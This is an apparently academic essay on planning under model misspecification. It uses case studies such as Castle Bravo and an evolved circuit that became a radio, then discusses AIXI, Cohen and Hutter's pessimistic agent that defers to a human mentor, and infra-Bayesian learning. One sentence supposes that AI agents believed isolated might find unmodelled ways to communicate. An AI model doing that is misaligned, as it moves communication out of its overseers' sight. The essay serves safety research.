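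If Birge was right, the shared error came from selection. The investigators in effect searched for agreement with the accepted value, though nobody was trying to get a low one. Because they shared that value, using different methods did not make their results independent. The correction came from radar engineers outside this group. During the Second World War, they got distances that didn't match the ground surveys, and the discrepancies largely disappeared when they used a higher speed of light.

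The old measurements of the speed of light also support planning for the worst case. If each ± is one standard deviation, doubling the ranges takes Anderson's first result up to 299,801 km/s, which is above the true value, but takes Birge's combined estimate only to 299,784 km/s. Combining the results had narrowed the range, as it should when errors are independent, but these were not. Someone who had kept all the separate ranges and planned for the highest value in them would have been safe.

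### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in the Castle Bravo test. The yield was 15 megatons. *The BRAVO Test* gives the predicted yield as 5 megatons, while Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives it as 6 or 7. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the designers didn't realise how much the fuel, a lithium compound, would add to the yield. Neutrons turn lithium into tritium, which then takes part in fusion. The designers had counted on lithium-6, which made up 40% of the lithium, to produce tritium, but the remaining lithium-7 produced it too.

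Physicists knew of this reaction, although people often say that the designers left it out. *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (Bates and Chadwick, 2024) describes a paper, published on the day of the test, that estimated how readily fast neutrons produce tritium from lithium-7. Its estimate was about a seventh of the modern figure, though it covered only one of the ways this can happen. The reaction may therefore be better described as badly underestimated than as missing.

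The planners also had a worst-case estimate of the yield, and the actual yield did not exceed it. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), an official US history of the test, reports that the task force protected equipment against the most probable yield but people against the highest possible one. At the task force's request, the designers had calculated an upper limit that allowed for 15 megatons. The head of the scientific group used an even higher limit to set the distances for aircraft, which may have prevented immediate deaths.

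Fallout did the worst harm, and the planners' worst case for it failed. Before Mike, an earlier test of about 10 megatons, they had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. But the instruments detected puzzlingly little fallout, and most of the debris seemed to have stayed in the upper atmosphere. For Bravo, the planners decided that people could stay on the neighbouring atolls. The night before the test, they plotted where the fallout would go under the worst wind they thought possible at 10,000 feet. The plot pointed towards Rongelap and Rongerik, at least 12 hours away, and they concluded that no fallout should get there.

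The fallout that reached the atolls came from much higher, in the part of the cloud above the weather, and fell far sooner than the planners expected. About 665 islanders received too much radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield, because the size of the cloud depends only weakly on the yield. A later 7-megaton test produced a cloud of about the same height and width.

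The planners varied the wind but made the same assumption about the upper atmosphere in every case, so their pessimistic case did not protect them. After the Mike test, they had also dropped a more cautious view of fallout, much as the fish farm's planner dropped the algae model after quiet nights on the usual feed. The failure came from a shared simplification based on very little data. Although the planners chose the day for its winds, optimisation had little to do with the failure, since Kunkle and Ristvet judge that the wind forecast was essentially correct.

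### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm tested many random variations on real hardware, kept those that scored best and varied them again. One of the winning circuits worked as a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the circuits that worked as intended were often hard to understand afterwards.

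Optimisation found a missing mechanism here, but models without that mechanism would have underrated the circuit, whereas a floor breaks when models overrate a choice. Circuit models that left out radio waves would have predicted no signal, so a max-min planner relying on them would never have built the circuit. The algorithm could discover the effect only because it tested circuits in the real world. The laboratory test did overrate the circuit in another way, because the circuit would stop working anywhere without the right computers nearby.

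Unmodelled connections could also arise between AI systems, for example if agents that their developers believed to be isolated found a way to communicate.

### How often the truth falls outside the range

Castle Bravo, the evolved radio and the old values for the speed of light are famous because they were surprising, so they can't show how often a set of models fails. Surveys that include the successes are better for that. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) summarises a 1986 survey by Henrion and Fischhoff of successive measurements of physical constants. Between about 10% and 40% of new results differed from the old ones by more than 2.3 reported standard deviations, compared with the 2% expected if errors were normal and of the stated size.

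*Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Two measurements of the same quantity should differ by more than five standard deviations less than once in a million comparisons. They did so in 2% of comparisons in medicine and 12% of comparisons between laboratories. The differences had heavy tails, which make selection dangerous when errors are shared. Shared errors can come from an influence nobody has thought of. For the first five years of a large particle collider, no one knew that stray currents from local electric trains were affecting measurements of a particle's mass.

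These surveys measure the size of errors, but a floor fails only if the errors all go in the same harmful direction. US government forecasts of energy use in 1990 each gave a low, a middle and a high figure, from runs of a model with different assumptions. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, examined forecasts for about 180 parts of the energy sector and found that the ranges were far too narrow. The curve that fits the errors puts almost half of them beyond two standard deviations, where a normal distribution would put 5%. But the errors were too high about as often as they were too low, with no large bias across the sectors.

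Even so, an investor who had picked the part of the energy sector with the highest low forecast would have tended to pick one where even the low forecast was too high, because of the optimizer's curse. Neither these forecasts nor the physical measurements tested this, because nobody was selecting plans by their worst score. The reward-model experiment did select by worst score, but it used small networks that scored text, so it is unknown how often a capable max-min planner would run into a shared error.

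Diverse models sometimes bracket the truth. Climate researchers have checked whether observations fall within the spread of an ensemble about as often as they should. Ensembles of models from different centres have done reasonably well, and generally better than ensembles made by varying the settings of one model. This is compatible with a low effective number of independent models, since even a few can lie on both sides of the truth. However, these checks used observations of a climate that the developers already knew.

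Hammitt and Shlyakhter note that weather forecasters' rain probabilities and temperature ranges are well calibrated, because forecasters predict many similar events and soon find out whether they were right. The planners of Castle Bravo, by contrast, had only one earlier explosion of comparable size to learn from.

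## Widening the set to all computable worlds and unnamed catastrophes

One way to avoid leaving out the true world is to include every world a computer program can simulate. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, does this. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI treats all computable dynamics and reward functions as hypotheses about the world, updates their probabilities as observations come in, and plans with the resulting mixture.

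### Every world that a program can simulate

There are infinitely many programs, but each is a finite string of symbols, so we can list them all, starting with the shortest. A set that can be listed this way is called countable, and a planner can give every member a positive prior, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The usual choice gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, which favours simple worlds.

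Most infinite sequences of heads and tails are not the output of any program. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) make the same point about game strategies in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Probabilistic models reduce this problem. A one-line program that gives heads a probability of 1/2 is a true model of a fair coin, even though no program is likely to predict the actual tosses. The set usually also includes *semicomputable* worlds, whose probabilities a program can approach from below without ever establishing how close it is.

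Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider this set large enough to make realizability an "innocuous" assumption. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the set's members as the most general environments, "in some arguable sense". This still assumes that the real world is computable, but that is a much weaker assumption than that one of three models of a fish farm is correct.

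The set is too large for the plain max-min rule. It includes programs that fit every observation so far and then predict zero reward forever, whatever the planner does. If zero is the lowest possible reward, every plan has a worst-case value of zero, so the rule ranks them all equally. The planner therefore has to drop improbable models, which makes its guarantee depend on the prior probability of the true world, as with the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues. If the shortest program for the true world has 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, its prior is about $10^{-301}$. For 95% confidence, the guardrail's $\alpha$ would have to be below about $5 \times 10^{-303}$.

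Nobody can run such a planner exactly. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI isn't even limit computable. A quantity is *limit computable* if some program produces a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, although there may be no way to tell when they are close. The paper also constructs a limit-computable version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward. But a planner on real hardware has to stop at some point, and it can test only programs that are short and fast enough to run, so its model set is again limited and may not contain the true world.

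### Worlds that contain other planners

AIXI has no limit on computing power, but its set still leaves out some worlds that matter. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its set. A world containing a second AIXI can therefore be outside the first one's set.

Game theorists met this difficulty earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to play well against one another if each initially assigns positive probability to the others' actual strategies. They called this condition a grain of truth. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that set.

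*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to any belief about such opponents is also in the set. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response to some beliefs is outside the set.

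Their general solution uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program can query whether some program outputs 1 with a probability above $p$. When the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle answers at random. This avoids the paradox described in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), in which a program queries the oracle about itself and then does the opposite of the answer. If such a program queries whether it is more likely than not to output 1, the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so a random answer is correct.

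Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to construct a set that contains all computable policies and the planners that maximise expected reward over the set. Wyeth and colleagues later found that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. So a very large set can include planners as powerful as the planner that uses the set. But all the planners have to use the same oracle, and the results are about expected reward, not the max-min rule. Programs can approximate the oracle because it is limit computable, but the proof doesn't cover an approximation that stops early.

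A grain of truth doesn't guarantee good play either. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if they match. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the first player repeats heads, heads, tails for ever, and the second always shows heads. Either could win every round by exploiting the other's pattern. But each gives a high prior to models in which departing from its own routine brings zero reward for ever, so both keep to their routines and never find out that these models are false.

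### An agent that defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter use the same kind of model to prevent disasters. Their *pessimistic agent* has a mentor, such as a human, who can choose an action when asked. The agent keeps a countable set of world models and a set of models of the mentor's policy. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are scaled to the same range.

At each step, the agent ranks its world models by posterior and takes them from the top until their combined posterior exceeds a fixed threshold $\beta$. These models form the set $M_\beta$. If the posteriors are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, $M_\beta$ contains the top two models when $\beta$ is 0.85, the top three when it is 0.95, and all four when it is 0.99. The agent then applies the max-min rule to $M_\beta$.

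Before acting, the agent decides whether to defer to the mentor. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posteriors, and calculates how much the mentor would earn in that world. If this exceeds the lowest value of the agent's own plan by more than a random positive amount, the agent defers and the mentor chooses the action. For example, if the agent's plan has a lowest value of 0.6, the mentor would earn 0.9, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent defers with 15% probability. It also defers whenever every available plan has a lowest value of zero.

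### Why the agent doesn't cause new kinds of event

Let $E$ be an event that the agent's history either does or doesn't show, such as "the farm has ordered the new additive". Formally, $E$ is a set of histories that each end with an action. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause $E$ unless the mentor has already caused it.

The proof uses a modified copy of the true world $e$, called $e_E$, which is identical to $e$ until $E$ happens and gives zero reward from then on. This copy must be in the model set. A program for $e_E$ can run the program for $e$, check at each new action whether $E$ has happened, and set the reward to zero once it has. Cohen and Hutter's set contains all models within certain limits on time and memory. They choose the limits so that adding a sufficiently easy check to any model in the set gives another model in the set.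 So if the set contains $e$, it also contains $e_E$. Let $c$ be the ratio of their priors, $P(e_E)/P(e)$.

Until $E$ happens, $e$ and $e_E$ give exactly the same probability to every observation. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both of their weights by the same factor at every step, and after any history $h$ without $E$,

$$P(e_E \mid h) = c\,P(e \mid h)$$

By the same argument as for the guardrail, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true world stays above $\delta P(e)$ forever. When it does, the posterior of the copy stays above $c\,\delta\,P(e)$.

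The models outside $M_\beta$ have a combined posterior below $1-\beta$, so any model with a posterior of at least $1-\beta$ must be in $M_\beta$. So if $1-\beta$ is at most $c\,\delta\,P(e)$, the copy stays in $M_\beta$ until $E$ happens.

Now suppose the agent considers an action that would cause $E$. Under the copy, every reward from that action onwards is zero, so any plan that starts with it has a lowest value of zero. If some other plan has a positive lowest value, the agent prefers it. Otherwise every plan has a lowest value of zero and the agent defers to the mentor. In neither case does the agent cause $E$. Solving for $\delta$ gives the theorem:

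$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \ge 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c\,P(e)}$$

The copy is a false model, since ordering an additive doesn't really end all rewards forever. It protects the agent in the same way as the fish farm's false model of algae. Zero is the lowest possible reward, so the copy can't overrate a plan that causes $E$ at once, even though it includes nothing about the toxin.

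The designers don't have to know what $E$ is either. The only step that depends on chance is the one about the true world's posterior, and this step is the same for every event. For a given $\beta$, the guarantee therefore holds with 99% probability simultaneously for all events with a large enough $c$, including those nobody has thought of.

### How much pessimism the theorem requires

Suppose the true world has a prior of one in a million and $c$ is 0.001. For 99% safety, $1-\beta$ can be at most $0.01 \times 0.001 \times 0.000001$, which is $10^{-11}$. The agent would have to consider models that make up more than 99.999999999% of its posterior. With 10 billion equally probable models, it would have to consider all of them.

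Cohen and Hutter argue that the small prior is less of a problem than it appears, because the mentor could act alone at first while the agent learns. The agent's posterior would then become its new prior. If this learning raised the true world's probability to one half, $1-\beta$ could be as high as 5 in a million. But observation can't raise $c$, because the true world and its copy fit the data equally well until $E$ happens.

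A ratio of $c = 0.001$ is also generous. With a prior of $2^{-\ell}$, $c$ is about $2^{-k}$ for a copy that needs $k$ extra bits of program to recognise $E$. So 0.001 corresponds to ten extra bits, and there are only about a thousand ten-bit strings. For an event that takes 100 bits to describe, $c$ is about $10^{-30}$.

### If the true world is missing

The theorem assumes that the true world is in the set, but part of its protection holds without this assumption. Cohen and Hutter point out that their proof works for any set in which every model has a copy for $E$, but they still follow the copy of the true world. If we instead follow all the copies together, we get a result that they don't state but that their construction implies.

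Suppose that for every model in the set, the set also holds a copy that gives zero reward for ever once $E$ happens. Models that differ only in what they predict after $E$ share the same copy. Suppose that each copy has at least a fraction $c$ of the combined prior of the other models that share it. Until $E$ happens, a copy and the models that share it predict the same observations, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio between them. Let $S$ be the combined posterior of all the copies. The other models then have a combined posterior of $1-S$, and adding up over all the copies gives

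$$S \ge c\,(1-S), \qquad \text{so} \qquad S \ge \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If $M_\beta$ contained no copies, its posterior would be at most $1-S$, which is no more than $1/(1+c)$. So if $\beta$ exceeds $1/(1+c)$, $M_\beta$ always contains at least one copy. Under that copy, any action that causes $E$ is worth zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers, as before, and is never the first to cause $E$.

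This argument doesn't involve the true world. It holds for every possible series of observations, not just with 99% probability, provided that at least one model gives those observations a positive probability, since otherwise there is no posterior.

Suppose two false models, A and B, have priors of 0.48 and 0.32, and their copies have priors of 0.12 and 0.08. Then $c$ is 0.25, and the copies have 20% of the total. If the data favour B over A by 1,000 to 1, the posterior of A's copy falls to 0.0003 and that of B's copy rises to almost 0.2, so the copies still have 20% together. With a $\beta$ of 0.85, $M_\beta$ first contains A, B and A's copy, and later B and B's copy. A copy can drop out only if other copies gain enough to replace it.

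The required pessimism also falls, because no single model has to stay in the set. The table compares the two results for events of different lengths, assuming a prior of one in a million for the true world and 99% safety in the original theorem.

| Extra bits to recognise $E$ | Approximate $c$ | Limit on $1-\beta$ in the original theorem | Limit on $1-\beta$ with all copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
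| 10 | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-11}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| 30 | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-17}$ | $10^{-9}$ |
| 100 | $10^{-30}$ | $10^{-38}$ | $10^{-30}$ |

The condition on shared copies matters because if ten equally probable models share one copy, whose prior is $c$ times that of each model, the copy has only $c/10$ of their combined prior. A prior over programs avoids this problem. If we add the same $k$ bits of code to every program to make it check for $E$, each program gets a version with $2^{-k}$ times its weight. The copy's prior is then the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it.

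Ebtekar and Cohen reach a similar result in a different way. Real rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, but some of the agent's models predict a reward of $-L$ forever after some event. The agent averages the predictions of its models instead of using the worst one, and hands control to a mentor when the best available average is −1 or lower. If models that predict $-L$ from now on have a combined posterior probability of $p$, the average is at most $1 - (L+1)p$. If $p$ is 0.001, an $L$ of 1,999 is enough to trigger the handover.

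They prove that if $L$ is large enough for the complexity of $E$, the agent never causes $E$ before a mentor does. The true world's prior doesn't appear in this bound, and the safety proof doesn't assume that the set contains the true world. One precedent doesn't remove the protection, because "the second time $E$ happens" is also a simple event. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum, the theorem guarantees that the agent won't cause $E$ until $E$ has happened 36 times.

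### Recognising the action that leads to disaster

All of these results require some program in the set to recognise $E$ from the history of actions and observations. This can be easy. For example, if the fish farm orders from a catalogue of 8,192 items, 13 bits are enough to pick out the additive, so $c$ is roughly 1/8,000. The agent won't be the first to order the additive, even if every model leaves out the toxin.

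The result is much weaker if $E$ is "the sensors have shown dead fish". Since $E$ is a set of histories that end with an action, it first happens when the agent acts after seeing the dead fish. At that point every action causes $E$, so the agent defers to the mentor, which satisfies the theorem but happens after the fish have died.

A copy of the true world would give some warning, because it predicts that the additive will kill the fish and so counts only the rewards up to their death. But if the true world is missing and no model includes the toxin, the copies don't predict any deaths and give the additive the same value as the original models do.

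To prevent the deaths, $E$ has to be something like "the agent takes an action that will eventually kill the fish". In his online summary of the work, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen points out that this counts as an event, which happens as soon as the agent takes the action. The theorem therefore applies to it if a program within the set's limits can recognise it, though Cohen warns that there may be no such program.

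Recognising such an action requires working out its consequences. A program that contains the true world could do this by simulating the future, if it had enough time. But suppose the true world is missing because every program that includes the toxin's chemistry is too slow for the set. A program that uses this chemistry to recognise the dangerous orders will probably be too slow as well. Leaving the true world out of the set then causes the same problem as before.

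Simulating the world isn't always necessary, because a broader event may include the dangerous action. "The farm orders a feed it has never ordered before" is simple and includes the additive. However, once the mentor has ordered one new feed and rewards have continued, the data refute every copy for that event. Narrower events, such as a second new feed or this particular one, still give some protection. The hardest case is a danger within familiar actions. If the toxin formed in the usual feed under some complicated combination of humidity, temperature and storage time, only a long program might separate the dangerous meals from the thousands of safe ones. If that program were 1,000 bits long, $c$ would be about $10^{-301}$.

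Another approach is to describe the mentor instead of the danger. Cohen and Hutter apply their theorem to the event "the agent takes an action that the mentor would never take". If a program in the set can recognise such actions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take one. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses a similar idea to keep a trained policy close to a trusted one, and states the rule as "Don't do anything I might never do". This approach requires no model of the toxin, but it still requires a model of the mentor good enough to tell which actions they would never take. It also relies on the mentor's judgement, and a mentor who doesn't know about the toxin might order the additive.

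### What happens to performance

Cohen and Hutter also prove that if the true world is in the set, the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, while its probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also earn more than the mentor. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

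These results don't hold if the true world is missing, because they depend on the true world keeping a positive posterior, which forces the other models in $M_\beta$ to agree with it about the agent's actual policy. Suppose every model predicts a value of 0.9 for the agent's routine and 0.8 for the mentor's. The agent then never defers, even if its routine is actually worth 0.2. If all the models fit the low rewards equally badly, Bayes' rule leaves their posterior weights unchanged. The copies for $E$ don't help either, because the routine never causes $E$. The general guarantee therefore fails, although the agent still never causes $E$ first.

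The true world's prior, $w$, also affects how often Ebtekar and Cohen's agent asks for help. If the real rewards never fall below zero, the expected number of steps at which it hands over for safety is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

With an $L$ of 2,000, a discount factor of 0.9 and a prior of one in a million, this is about 276,000 steps. If the prior is zero, nothing guarantees that the agent will ever stop asking.

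Both agents also avoid harmless new events, since they can't distinguish these from dangerous ones. In his online summary, Cohen is unsure how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough to be safe. He also warns that practical approximations might lose the safety results. In one approximation he suggests, an adversary takes each proposed plan and searches for a simple world model that fits past observations but makes the plan look bad. The adversary wouldn't have to list every program, but it would have to find such a model whenever the plan was dangerous. The theorem doesn't show that a limited search would succeed.

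## Partial hypotheses that describe only some of the world

Every world in AIXI's set is a complete model that assigns a probability to everything the planner might observe. A hypothesis could instead describe one regularity and leave everything else open. The real world would then only have to satisfy some hypothesis in the set, even if none described it in full. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of learning and planning with such hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. They wanted an agent that behaves well in a world too complex for it to model, as long as the world has "some easy-to-compute properties that can be exploited".

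### What a partial hypothesis leaves open

Their standard example is a world that produces an endless sequence of bits, every other one a 0. The partial hypothesis "every even-numbered bit is 0" corresponds to the set of all probability distributions that make those bits certain to be 0. Within this set, the odd-numbered bits can follow any distribution at all. The set is closed and convex, so it is a credal set. The planner scores a plan by its *lower expectation*, the worst average result over the set $\Psi$:

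$$\underline{E}_\Psi[f] = \min_{\mu \in \Psi} E_\mu[f]$$

Here $f$ is the plan's reward for each possible sequence of observations. Suppose the planner can bet one point on each bit or pass. If it bets on 0 at every even position and passes at every odd one, it earns half a point per turn under every distribution in the set. Betting on the odd bits as well can't raise this guarantee, because for any way of betting on them, there is a distribution in the set under which those bets make no profit.

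In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy noted that the hypothesis that every even bit is 0 would still be true if no program could compute the odd bits. A Bayesian agent must assign a probability to every bit, and if all its models are simple programs, it is certain that the whole world is simple. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that an ideal predictor that mixes all programs still learns to predict the 0s, whatever the odd bits are, but nobody can run that predictor.

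A single 1 at an even position refutes the hypothesis that every even bit is 0. A looser version, that each even bit is 0 with at least 95% probability, allows occasional exceptions and still guarantees 0.45 points per turn. The loosest hypothesis, that anything can happen, is true in every world, but it guarantees only the zero points that the planner gets by never betting. Including it is an easy way to make sure that a set contains a true hypothesis, but ensuring that the set contains a useful one is much harder.

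*Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* describes a way to get a true partial hypothesis without knowing all the details of a system. The method groups the states of a detailed model. For each group and action, the partial hypothesis allows every transition that the detailed model gives for any state in the group, and any mixture of those transitions. If the detailed model is true, so is the partial hypothesis, and any limit on losses under the partial hypothesis also holds under the detailed model.

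One example of a partial hypothesis concerns a population of Sumatran tigers. If conservationists do nothing about poaching, the tigers' chance of extinction in a year depends on how well connected their territories are, which is hard to measure. The hypothesis says only that this chance is between 8% and 20% each year, and it can vary from year to year. If the hypothesis is true, the population's chance of surviving five years of neglect is at least about 33%. The conservationists don't need to know the true connectivity to rely on this bound, but the yearly chance of extinction must stay within the range they assumed.

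### Averaging over hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent starts with many partial hypotheses and gives hypothesis $i$ a prior weight $\zeta_i$. It chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_i \zeta_i \min_{\mu \in \Psi_i(\pi)} E_\mu[r]$$

where $r$ is the total reward and $\Psi_i(\pi)$ contains every distribution over histories that hypothesis $i$ allows if the agent follows $\pi$. The agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis but averages across hypotheses.

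This averaging avoids a problem with the plain max-min rule. When the set contains all computable worlds, it includes programs that predict zero reward forever, which make all plans look equally bad. The discussion beneath Kosoy and Appel's introduction gives the example of an agent that assigns 95% probability to an ordinary gambling game and 5% to the hypothesis that anything could happen, including a fatal meteor. The second hypothesis gives every action the same score, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the agent instead took the worst case over both hypotheses, the meteor could dominate its decisions.

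The guarantee applies to a *learnable* set of hypotheses, for which some policy eventually does well whichever hypothesis is true. In any world that satisfies a hypothesis in the set, the agent eventually earns at least about as much as it could have guaranteed by knowing that hypothesis from the start. If several hypotheses are true, this holds for the one with the highest guarantee, but the agent doesn't automatically benefit from combining them. For example, if "every even bit is 0" and "every odd bit is 1" are both in the set and both true, each guarantees half a point per turn. Knowing both would earn a full point, but the agent is sure to reach that only if the set also contains the combined hypothesis.

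The guarantee is also about the long run, so a true hypothesis in the set may not prevent the first disaster. On the fish farm, models A, B and C all overestimated the value of the toxic additive. Suppose the planner adds a true partial hypothesis that doesn't mention the toxin. It says only that the usual plan is worth at least 5 and that a new feed could do anything, down to a loss of 50. If this hypothesis has a weight of 10% and the three models share the rest equally, the usual plan scores 5.9 and the additive scores 2.8, so the planner keeps the usual plan. If the weight is only 1%, the usual plan scores 6.0 and the additive scores 8.1, so the planner buys the additive. The two plans score the same at a weight of about 4.6%.

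### Updating the hypotheses

Applying Bayes' rule separately to each distribution in a set can make an agent abandon a good plan. In an example from Kosoy and Appel, an agent sees a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two payoff rules applies. Under the first, it earns 1 if its answer matches the coin and 0 otherwise. Under the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

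| Plan | First rule | Second rule | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what the coin shows | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Without randomising, the agent can't do better than always saying "tails". But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer could earn 0. The two answers then look equally good, so the agent no longer has a reason to say "tails".

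The remedy is to keep track of what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails, which adds 0.5 to its average under the first rule and 0.25 under the second. With these amounts included, the lowest value of saying "tails" is again 0.5, and the lowest value of saying "heads" is 0.25. Infra-Bayesian agents therefore store two numbers with each distribution: a weight for the branch the agent is in, and the value from branches that the observations have ruled out.

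### A predictor that chooses the question

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) uses a betting game to show how a Bayesian can lose when someone else exploits its model. The game has two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. A powerful predictor knows both answers and can foresee how its opponent will bet. The predictor chooses one question to ask, and the opponent can bet on yes, bet on no or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

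A Bayesian called Bob gives yes and no equal chances on either question, so he expects to gain 5 cents from each bet. He would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. In all other cases, the predictor can ask one that he will get wrong, so his average result is

$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1.10 - \tfrac{3}{4} \times 1 = -0.475$$

A different probability distribution wouldn't help Bob, as long as he assumes that his bet can't affect the answer. Whatever he believes about how the predictor chooses, he must give one of the two answers a probability of at least one half, so he always expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on it.

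An infra-Bayesian called Ingrid uses a credal set that leaves open how the predictor picks the question. For any pair of bets, the set contains a distribution in which the predictor tends to pick the losing one. If she bet on just the first question, the predictor could ask it only when she would be wrong, and she would lose 50 cents per round on average. She therefore declines to bet, which guarantees her 0.

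Bob's model is accurate about the questions as a whole, just as the farm's models were right about the average tank. But the predictor picks the questions where his bet is wrong. With ten questions to choose from, it could make Bob lose more than 99.9% of his bets. A max-min planner would lose in the same way if all its models assumed that the predictor chose questions at random, because each model would overestimate the return from betting. Ingrid is protected because she leaves open how the question is chosen, and she would lose that protection if all her hypotheses assumed a random choice.

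An agent could do even better than by declining if it picked its answers with a coin whose tosses the predictor can't foresee. It would win half its bets and gain 5 cents per round. Kosoy and Appel don't assume that the agent has such a coin, because a real random number generator may be biased or others may be able to inspect it.

### How quickly an agent can learn

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves upper bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent takes an action $a$, makes an observation $o$ and gets a known reward $r(a,o)$ between 0 and 1. A hypothesis $M$ gives a credal set $M(a)$ for each action. A world $\theta$ satisfies $M$ if, after any history and action $a$, the distribution of the next observation lies in $M(a)$. A world that satisfies $M$ can still change from round to round and react to the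 agent's past actions, as people might react to a household robot.

The *regret* for a hypothesis is the agent's largest possible shortfall from what the hypothesis guarantees:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,T) = \max_{\theta \text{ satisfies } M} \Big( T \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} E_\mu[r] - E_\theta[\text{total reward}] \Big)$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

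One algorithm for predicting with partial hypotheses simulates a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that would profit reliably if the hypothesis were true and the market's probabilities kept violating it. The algorithm sets the probabilities so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can profit forever. The market's predictions must therefore come close to satisfying every true hypothesis.

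A market's prediction can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. Suppose the hypothesis guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 for some action, the action really earns 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. Adding a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever the market overestimates rewards, limits this error.

The algorithm uses the market's predictions to choose actions that earn well or help to tell the hypotheses apart. Its regret is at most

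$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta$$

The first term depends on the *decision-estimation coefficient*, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$, which measures how much reward the agent may have to give up while it can't yet tell the hypotheses apart. $\alpha$ limits the total overestimate of rewards, and $\delta$ is the chance that the limits on the market's errors fail. For 10,000 rounds and a $\delta$ of 1%, $\alpha$ is about 470 points out of a possible 10,000. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm. Going from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises the limit on the market's total inaccuracy from about 12 to 19, so a large set requires little extra data.

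For tasks that restart after each episode, Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $T$ the number of episodes. The bound assumes finitely many observable states and rewards scaled so that an episode's total is at most about 1. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on average regret per episode falls to 10% of the maximum reward after about 50 million episodes. The earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$, so the new one is better for long runs. However, their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

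The theorems give no bound for a world that violates every hypothesis in the set, because the maximum in the definition of regret is only over worlds that satisfy $M$. The framework therefore still assumes realizability, though Appel and Kosoy describe its version of the assumption as "much weaker and more realistic".

### The first implementation

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated decisions, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They first gave it one ordinary prior and no further uncertainty, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four two-armed slot-machine games, as the theory predicts.

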